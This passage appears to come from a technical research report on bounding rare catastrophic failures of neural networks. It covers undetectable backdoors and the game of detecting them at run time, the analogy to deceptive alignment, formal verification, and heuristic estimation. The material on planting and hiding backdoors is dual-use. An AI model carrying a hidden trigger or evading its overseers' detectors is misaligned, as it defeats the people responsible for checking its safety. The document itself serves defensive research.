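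The proof assumes a dishonest trainer and a random first layer that further training does not change. Most networks go through many steps of gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting weights to lower the loss), and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden backdoors would still work afterward. The key to their lattice-based backdoor also gives little advantage, because someone without it can efficiently do better than the backdoor does, according to an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn reported in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

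Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to networks with many layers. Their result requires whole-number inputs, a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that never stretch or shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, weights with and without the backdoor have such similar distributions that even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs. In their demonstration, the network treated a picture of an ankle boot and a heavily altered version of it as much more alike than two ordinary boots.

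Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. Rigging the first layer gives the trainer a pair from the start, rather than making a safe network dangerous. Proof that nobody tampered with the training of these networks would therefore not show that the strange behavior was absent.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Researchers who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell when an input triggers one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's outputs over several noisy copies of each input. This works if the backdoor needs only a small change to the input and small changes don't affect the right answer. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change.

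*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes detection at run time as a game. An attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f that returns 0 or 1. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker must find a second function, f*, that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

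The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on a few inputs, call either one the original, and use one of those inputs as the trigger. The defender would then have no basis for telling which function had the backdoor.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by retraining. The defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect function's behavior, each small enough that it probably contains no input where f and f* differ. The new models therefore learn f. If most of them disagree with the suspect function on the input in question, the defender flags that input. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way because the new models can learn from more data without encountering them.

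The defense is reliable only if ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. If it is a billion, the constants in the proof give the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning when ε is 10⁻¹², but guarantee nothing better than guessing when ε is 10⁻⁹.

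A defender with limited computing power can lose even when f and f* differ on only one input. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. They assume that one-way functions exist, and that there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, which rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that behave identically. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose answers look random and flips its answer on the trigger. Even with the complete circuit and the trigger, the defender does only negligibly better than a coin toss.

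Training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. But Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that trained networks are largely obfuscated in an informal sense, since people still struggle to understand them. It also notes that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily win, so records of how a model was trained might help where the finished weights don't. The random trigger is the weakest part of the comparison with AI systems that misbehave deliberately, because their triggers would depend on their own reasoning. Retraining such a system from scratch might reproduce the problem.

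Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 leaves, all 64-bit inputs are equally likely, and the backdoored tree differs from the original only on the trigger. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along the trigger's paths through the two trees gets the same conflicting outputs. For the trigger to be the only such input, the two paths together must check all 64 bits, so at least one path has 32 steps or more. The chance that a random trigger takes such a long path through the original tree is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³², or about one in four million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, where the defender can flag any input with a path that long.

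The defender needs to run the tree only once and doesn't need to know its average accuracy. The defense works because an input that causes rare behavior in a tree takes a long path through it, which the defender can see. Nobody has found an equally reliable sign of rare behavior in language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested detectors of unusual internal activity on models trained to behave oddly in response to simple triggers. Some detectors identified the anomalous inputs very well, but the results were inconsistent overall.

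### When average error does limit the tail

Under some conditions, a small average error does rule out large rare ones. Suppose the detector returns 1 when some danger score exceeds a threshold, and let r(x) be M's score minus E's. If E's score always stays at least g below the threshold, M can trigger the detector only when r(x) exceeds g. The average error is the root-mean-square (RMS) size of r, σ = √(E[r(x)²]). The remaining problem is to find the probability that r is many times larger than σ.

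For an arbitrary error, Chebyshev's inequality says only that the probability of exceeding t times σ is at most 1/t². At 56 times σ, that is about one in 3,100. The bound is much stronger if r is a polynomial of low degree and the inputs are independent Gaussian variables. A polynomial of degree k multiplies at most k inputs together in any term. Hypercontractivity, a property of such polynomials, prevents them from being tiny almost everywhere and huge on a very rare set. For any q ≥ 2, it says that

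E[|r|^q]^(1/q) ≤ (q − 1)^(k/2) σ.

Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues (2009), in *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions*, state this inequality for Gaussian inputs and for random ±1 inputs. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that |r| ≥ tσ by ((q − 1)^(k/2)/t)^q. Bun (2022), in *Hypercontractivity Continued*, sets q = t^(2/k)/e and obtains

P(|r| ≥ tσ) ≤ exp(−(k/2e) t^(2/k)), for t ≥ (2e)^(k/2).

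For degree 2 the bound is exp(−t/e), which is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ at t = 56. If the RMS error is 1 and E's score is always at least 56 below the threshold, M fails at most about once a day at a billion queries a day. *Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2009) proves a similar bound and shows that the exponent 2/k can't be improved.

In this case researchers can learn about the tail from a modest sample. Hypercontractivity also limits how much r² varies, so for degree 2 a million runs are enough to measure the average of r² to within about 1%. The theorem then uses that average to bound the probability of events a thousand times rarer than the rarest ones expected in the sample.

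The guarantee weakens quickly as the degree rises:

| What researchers know about the error | Error size with probability at most 10⁻⁹, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 1 | 11 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 56 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 790 |
| Polynomial of degree 8 | 39,000 |
| Only its RMS size (Chebyshev) | 32,000 |

By degree 8, at this level of probability, the theorem is less useful than Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the error's shape.

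The secret neuron shows how a network can fall outside the guarantee. On 64 bits of ±1, its output is a polynomial of degree 64, because singling out one string requires multiplying all the bits together. Its RMS size is 2⁻³², so an output of 1 is about four billion times σ. For degree 64, Bun's theorem applies only beyond about 3 × 10²³ times σ, so it doesn't limit this output.

The error for a trained network may not be a low-degree polynomial either. If each of 20 layers only squared its inputs, the degree could reach 2²⁰, or about a million. And a network built from ReLUs isn't a polynomial of any degree. Researchers could replace it with a low-degree polynomial that is close to it on average, but they would then have to bound the rare errors of that replacement, which is the problem they started with. Language models also take words as input, and words are neither Gaussian nor independent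 of one another.

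## Can a formal proof supply the bound instead?

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has sampled. If researchers prove that a network makes at most one mistake per 1,000 inputs on D, the limit is certain, whereas a test supports a limit only at some level of confidence, such as 95%. The drawback is the amount of computation a proof can require. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, but GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), any reliable verifier that treats a model as a black box needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs, so a shorter proof has to use the weights.

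### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used mechanistic explanations to shorten such proofs. They trained small one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The task has only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could also check every one. They trained 151 models, each from different random starting weights, and ran 102 proof strategies on each. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They tested another 604 models on lists of various lengths.

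The models all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number. This explanation shows what a proof can skip. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can assume the least favorable order instead of checking every order. A property of one-layer attention also lets the proof check only lists with at most three distinct numbers, because a model that is right on the simplified versions of a list must be right on the list itself.

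Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes whatever value would hurt accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", in contrast to the usual practice of filling the gap with zeros or typical activations. Any list that the model might get wrong under these assumptions counts as wrong. The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy | Errors still allowed per million inputs |
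|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% | 800 |
| Check simplified lists | 34 million | 95.3% | 47,000 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 298,000 |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 651,000 |

Checking simplified lists takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and lowers certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next 16-fold reduction in computation lowers it by another 25 points. Some accuracy is lost when a proof takes the worst case for two parts of the model separately, because it may use two different values for a number they share, which can't happen in the model. The "mean+diff" trick moves most of that number's effect into one part, which reduces this error and doubles the certified accuracy.

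Among certain proofs of about the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. Researchers can therefore also use a proof to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such a proof as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores in their models is the product of four matrices, and a very simple table approximates it well. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the certified accuracy trivial.

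The same thing happens with a simple sum. A hundred errors of size 0.01 can add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it gives a reason the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, humanly understandable reason exists.

Depth makes this worse, as later research on larger models shows. The proofs for the number task had to be written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that reconstructs activations at many layers at once. If the reconstruction error at layer l is at most ε_l, and the layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most K_l, then

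ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + (new error at layer l).

If every layer can double the existing error and adds 0.01 of new error, the error bound after 12 layers is about 41. Part of the new error comes from features interacting inside a neuron. Training crosscoders to avoid such interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but its bound for the full model was still vacuous.

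The paper also reports progress on small networks that had learned group operations, a family of algebra problems. For these networks, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

### A proved average is not a proved tail

All the accuracy bounds above are averages over D. They limit a rare failure only if the failure also counts as a mistake. Suppose a catastrophe in the number task means answering 0 when one of the numbers is 63. Every such answer is wrong, so a proof that the error rate is at most 1% also proves that this catastrophe happens on at most 1% of inputs. The proof doesn't establish a smaller limit, because all of the roughly 168,000 mistakes it allows could be of this kind. If a harmful output can be correct, as when a language model accurately predicts the next line of a dangerous recipe, a bound on mistakes doesn't limit it.

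The theorem that Gross and colleagues use works for any scoring function, not just accuracy. Researchers could score an output 1 if it is safe and 0 if the catastrophe detector returns 1. Proving that the average score is at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ would then prove that the tail probability is at most 10⁻⁹. But that proof could leave at most one input in a billion uncertified, whereas the proof that checks simplified lists fails to certify about 4.6% of inputs that the models get right.

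### Proving that a region is safe

Researchers in neural network verification, an older field, try to prove that no input in a given region makes a network violate a given property. Most leading tools combine bound propagation, which calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the previous layer, with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases if those limits are too loose.

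For example, take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 that outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose that any output above 1.5 is dangerous. Each ReLU can be as large as 1, so simple bound propagation limits the output to 2, which is too high to prove the network safe. The verifier then splits the region at zero. In each half one of the ReLUs is always 0, so the output is at most 1 and both halves are safe. Better tools track how each value depends on the input, not just its range, and often split on whether a neuron is active instead of splitting the input region.

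Rarity doesn't slow this method the way it slows sampling. The earlier network with a secret neuron fails only on the 64-bit string s, so random testing would need around 10¹⁹ runs to find the failure. A verifier can split on the first bit and rule out the half where that bit differs from s, because the neuron can't become active there. Repeating this for each bit leaves only s after 64 splits. If the rest of the network is known to be safe, this proves that the tail probability is 2⁻⁶⁴ when all strings are equally likely.

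*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) turned the method into a general way to bound probabilities. Its algorithm cuts the input space into boxes and tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If safe boxes hold 99.5% of the probability, unsafe boxes 0.2% and undecided boxes 0.3%, the failure probability is between 0.2% and 0.5%. Further splitting narrows the range. This proves the kind of tail bound that a certified average can't provide, but an upper bound of 10⁻⁹ requires the unsafe and undecided boxes together to hold no more than a billionth of the probability.

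On problems involving ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. These networks have only five inputs, so halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for a small color image gives 2³⁰⁷². *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) therefore splits on neurons instead, and it did better than earlier methods on networks with more inputs, including image classifiers. For some input distributions, though, it may have to estimate each piece's probability by Monte Carlo sampling, which brings back the sampling error that a proof is supposed to remove.

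### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition gives a good picture of what is feasible. The 2025 round, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The next had 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Some examples:

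| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice meets a condition throughout a range of flight situations |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | The label holds throughout a region that contains a sentence's paraphrases |
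| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if selected pixels change slightly |

The proofs that cover a large part of the input space are for small networks with few inputs. For the largest network, each verification problem concerns slight changes to a single image. A bound on a tail probability needs proofs that cover a large part of the input space, because proving that a million images have safe neighborhoods does not show that images outside those neighborhoods are safe.

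The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That success rate partly reflects the choice of problems. For example, the proposers shrank the vision transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible. In a separate test of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 5% of them overall and 14% for one classifier. An upper bound on the failure rate has to include every undecided case as a possible failure.

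Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108 problems solved. AI might similarly speed up the writing of compact proofs, though that wouldn't stop their errors from compounding. Verifiers also have bugs. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. Its organizers eventually want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

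The competition also shows how to include a catastrophe detector. In one set of problems, an image generator is joined to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the picture, and the task is to determine whether the estimate is always close to the requested distance. A verifier could in principle treat a language model and its detector as a single network in the same way. The proof would then be about what the detector flags, including any mistakes it makes.

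Researchers have begun to apply verification to explanations too. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) joined a vision model and a circuit meant to explain it into one network, then used α,β-CROWN to test whether the outputs of the two provably stay close throughout a region of inputs. A successful proof gives evidence about disagreement inside that region that doesn't depend on sampling. Circuits found by sampling often failed the test, even for tiny changes to the input.

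Language models are harder to verify. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for GPT-2 when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model, Ladner and Althoff treated each layer separately, over a region built from activations that altered sentences had produced. Special training reduced the proved error bound for one autoencoder by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive the changes. Part of the reason is that GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings.

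*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether the predicted next token of the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2 stays the same under very small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. It certified 20 of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. But these certificates aren't strictly proofs, since the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of two, which was chosen because it gave no wrong certificates in 450 checks.

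### Why no method works on every network

Verification also faces a limit that better software can't remove. Deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that violates a property is NP-complete. An efficient method that worked for every network would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) had already shown that counting is at least this hard for networks restricted to binary values.

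These proofs encode logic problems as networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) starts with a formula made of clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its three true-or-false conditions holds. Four ReLUs represent each clause, and the network's highest possible output is a third of the number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. With 300 clauses, the output can reach 100 if some assignment satisfies them all, but at most 90 if every assignment breaks at least 30. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output ever exceeds 95 would distinguish these cases, which is known to be NP-hard. Adding a little random noise to every weight doesn't make verification easier, because it almost never closes the gap between 90 and 100.

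Using simpler networks or accepting approximate answers doesn't avoid the problem either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves similar results for networks only three neurons wide. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even approximating a network's highest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Estimating a tail probability to within a guaranteed factor of two on every network is also NP-hard, because the estimate would be zero exactly when no bad input existed, which would answer the original yes-or-no question. Monte Carlo sampling doesn't contradict this, because a million runs without a bad output can show that the probability is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁶, but not whether it is zero.

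All of these results concern the worst case over networks, and a particular network may be easy. Soltanalian says that the theorem doesn't show typical trained networks to be hard, and Boetius and colleagues note that the difficulty of counting in general doesn't determine which problems are solvable in practice. The difficulty for a particular network depends on whether its weights contain structure that a proof can use. A verifier needs only 64 splits to find the secret neuron's string, but the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed offers no such shortcut to anyone without the private key.

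Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this has drawbacks. One of the competition's classifiers labeled 83.5% of its 10,000 test images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label was right and stable under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel for only 66%. When the allowed change was 8/255, a classifier of the same design labeled 57% correctly, and the verifier certified 35%.

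## How can a heuristic argument put a number on an event never observed?

A proof has to allow for small errors adding up in the worst way unless it gives a reason for them to cancel. A heuristic argument instead treats the signs of the errors as independent coin flips unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. For a hundred errors, the chance that all are positive is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An event that rare will not show up in testing, but the argument still gives it a probability. That probability may be badly wrong, because the true chance could be one half if one part of the network sets all hundred signs at once.

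Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal method. The presumption is that someone who knows the averages of X and Y, but nothing about how the two are related, should estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. One of their examples is SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. To estimate how often all 256 bits are zero, they follow the bits through the function and treat the inputs to each operation as independent. Under that assumption, each output bit is zero half the time, so the probability that all 256 are zero is 2⁻²⁵⁶. Sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish this probability from 2⁻⁵¹².

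### Estimates that stay open to revision

A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess of the quantity's value, even if the set is empty. A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a purported proof and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, is never conclusive.

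Twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, illustrate how the revisions work. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so under the presumption of independence there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, or about 5,200 below one million. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Smaller corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower the estimate, leaving a net increase of about 30%, to 6,900. The actual number is 8,169. Much of the remaining gap comes from using the density of primes near one million for the whole range, although smaller numbers are more often prime.

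The only pair of consecutive primes is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, but the same first step predicts about 5,200 such pairs below one million. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, not the possibility that somebody will notice an overlooked connection. Another of their examples is the equation a³ + b³ = c³. A simple independence argument gives a probability of 1 that it has solutions in positive whole numbers. But any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones, so the probability falls from 1 to 0. A heuristic estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ therefore lacks the known level of confidence that an upper bound from a million clean test runs has.

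The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, an estimator given a proof that a quantity can't be negative shouldn't return a negative estimate, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate. The paper reports that no estimator with all six was known. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) reports that researchers still had neither a satisfactory list of properties nor an estimator to go with it.

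No estimator can move closer to the truth with every valid argument, so heuristic estimators aren't required to. Suppose a risk score is the sum of 1,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. The default estimate is 0, and the true total is probably within about 60 of it. Someone who calculates the terms and reveals only 500 negative ones can push the estimate down to −500 without saying anything false. Anyone who estimates risk from a developer's safety arguments therefore also has to account for how the developer chose them.

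Letting an opponent reply doesn't always fix this. If each positive term is +2 and each negative term is −1, and there are twice as many negative terms, the side arguing for a high total moves the estimate twice as far with each term it reveals. Christiano and colleagues think such failures may be limited to badly behaved quantities, but they can't yet say exactly which quantities those are.

### From three clauses to three rare conditions

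The Alignment Research Center gives a small example in which every step can be checked by hand. Five variables are each true or false with equal probability, and the question is how often this formula holds:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Each clause fails on one of the eight settings of its three variables, so it holds with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)³ = 0.670 that all three hold. They actually all hold in 20 of the 32 possible settings, a probability of 0.625.

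The estimate is too high because it assumes that clauses sometimes fail together, when no two of them can. The first clause fails only when x₃ is true and the second only when x₃ is false. The first and third need opposite values of x₄ to fail, and the second and third need opposite values of x₂. The failure probabilities therefore add up to 3/8, so the probability that all three clauses hold is exactly 0.625.

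The center also suggests treating the clauses as independent only after fixing the number of true variables. This improves the estimate for formulas where "not" is unusually rare or common, but here it moves the estimate from 0.6699 to 0.6700, slightly further from the true value.

Finding the exact answer for large formulas is as hard as the verification problems above, but a heuristic estimate does not need to be exact. For 200 random clauses with three different variables each, the estimate (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², is exactly the average over all such formulas. It could be a terrible estimate for a formula that somebody selected because it holds unusually often, and training selects networks in a similar way. The center hopes to correct for this by using the information that went into the selection, since training had to find that information with limited computation.

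The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the presumption of independence to a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is the product of their rates, 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates takes roughly three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. Three million is a bare minimum, because with a million samples per condition there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears, which makes the estimated product zero. Using 100 million samples per condition reduces the error to about 17% and still takes far fewer than 10¹⁸ samples.

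Now suppose that one input in 100 million contains a trigger that sets off all three conditions.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each condition | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Estimate assuming independence | 1.00 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| True tail probability | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Catastrophes at a billion queries a day | One every 2.7 million years | Ten a day |

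The true probability of catastrophe rises by ten orders of magnitude, while the rate of each condition rises by 1%. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 1% takes about 10 billion runs, in which the tester would already see around 100 catastrophes. Evidence of the risk therefore has to come from the model's structure. If a researcher finds a neuron that recognizes the trigger and feeds all three conditions, the estimate becomes the correct value, 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻¹⁸.

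Ignoring a correlation caused an error of only 7% in the formula with three clauses, because the event was common. For rare events, the error can easily be many orders of magnitude, even without a hidden trigger. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids, which must satisfy 27 conditions (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes). If the conditions were independent, a random grid would satisfy them all with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸². Calculating the probability for the boxes exactly, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, raises the estimate to 8 × 10⁻⁷⁴. The true probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

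A rare coincidence can also account for most of the probability at the far end of the tail. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls setting off in random directions from the left half of a frictionless pool table. If we assume the balls move independently, each soon has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on either side, and the remaining bias to the left shrinks exponentially. But if all 15 start out moving almost straight up and down, in separate columns, they never collide and never leave the left half. The probability of this shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, where t is the time, so this case eventually accounts for most of the bias. The independence estimate misses it because it assumes that every pair of balls has a new chance to collide at every moment.

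### Counting surprise

If arguments can mislead, researchers need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. The Alignment Research Center proposes "surprise accounting", which scores an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation's score is the sum of two terms, and a lower total is better. The first term counts how many things about the system had to be a certain way for the explanation to fit. The second measures how surprising the behavior still is to someone who accepts the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a fair coin flip carries one bit.

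The center's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
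| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the second explanation leaves 0.415 bits of surprise for each of the 256 inputs. The pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total, but the last step uses it. Together, the two patterns make one half of the circuit the exact negation of the other, and "something or its negation" is always true. The best explanation here is also a proof, though in general it needn't be. For a function like SHA-256, the center doesn't expect to do better than treating the output as random.

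Some of the bit counts are arbitrary. A reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only one bit, and the reply was that the only possible gates in the example are AND and OR, which are assumed to be equally likely. With a larger set of possible gates, the same observation would take more bits. The center acknowledges that this choice is an obstacle to formalizing the method.

For rare events, the score also depends on how many inputs it covers. In the example with three conditions, an explanation that includes the trigger saves about 33 bits each time the trigger appears, because it raises the probability of the joint event from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁸. Averaged over all inputs, the saving is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ bits per input. If describing the trigger takes 20 bits, the fuller explanation scores better only when the score covers more than about 60 million inputs. The center suggests first finding a good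 explanation of the model's general behavior, then "fine-tuning" it with an objective that concentrates on the tail.

### Modeling a network layer by layer

The center wants to calculate such arguments from a network's weights. It calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure instead of generalizing from sampled runs. Suppose a crude argument puts a network's average output at 0, but a researcher runs 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs settle the output only for those 100 inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept that sampling gives the more convincing answer in this case. But when an event is so rare that it never occurs in the sampled runs, the network's structure is the only remaining source of information.

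The Alignment Research Center describes a family of methods that treat the model and its catastrophe detector as one long network and work through it a layer at a time:

1. Start with the input distribution D.
2. Calculate how the next layer transforms the current distribution.
3. Replace the result, which is usually too complicated to store, with the closest member of a simple family of distributions.
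4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, and read off the probability that the output is 1.

Without step 3 the answer would be exact, but the calculation would usually be impossible.

The simplest useful family is the Gaussians. If "closest" means having the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, the closest Gaussian is the one with the same mean and covariance, so the method is called moment matching. Approximation is needed only at the ReLUs, because multiplying by a weight matrix A and adding a vector b turns a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ into another Gaussian, with mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ.

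If the input to a single ReLU is a standard Gaussian, the output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and it exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 inputs. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 4 with a probability of only 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 90,000 times too low. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, which reduces the variance without changing the upper tail. A Gaussian with this smaller variance has a much thinner upper tail.

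Wu expects moment matching to beat sampling on a network that computes ReLU(x − 10), with x a standard Gaussian. The output is almost always zero, so sampling won't distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. Whether moment matching does better depends on whether the researcher estimates the probability before or after fitting a Gaussian to the ReLU's output. Before the fit, the probability that the output exceeds 1 is the probability that x exceeds 11, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. After the fit, the standard deviation is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so an output of 1 is more than two trillion standard deviations from the mean and the estimate is useless.

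Another family describes each layer's activations as a sum of features, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Each vⱼ is a fixed direction, and the strengths aⱼ are independent, each with its own distribution, which need not be Gaussian. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that researchers use the features of one layer to find those of the next, and calculate a bound on the error instead of measuring it on samples. Suppose the detector flags a suggestion only if it scores too high in 20 directions at once, and each high score comes from a separate feature that is active on 1% of inputs. Because the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

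### What the KL objective leaves out

Independent features can represent rare events that a Gaussian can't, but only if the fitting procedure finds those features. The "lethality" feature mentioned earlier shows why minimizing KL divergence may miss them. Suppose one activation follows a standard Gaussian on ordinary inputs but jumps by 50 on one input in a billion, and the detector returns 1 whenever the activation exceeds 40. The tail probability is 10⁻⁹, but a Gaussian model that leaves out the jump estimates it at around 10⁻³⁵⁰.

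Yet the KL divergence between the true distribution and the plain Gaussian is only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Correcting a 1% error in the variance of one ordinary activation would reduce the divergence by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ nats, 20 times as much. If the model can include only a limited number of features, the fitting procedure will improve the fit to many ordinary activations before it includes lethality.

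### Why the center considers the framework flawed

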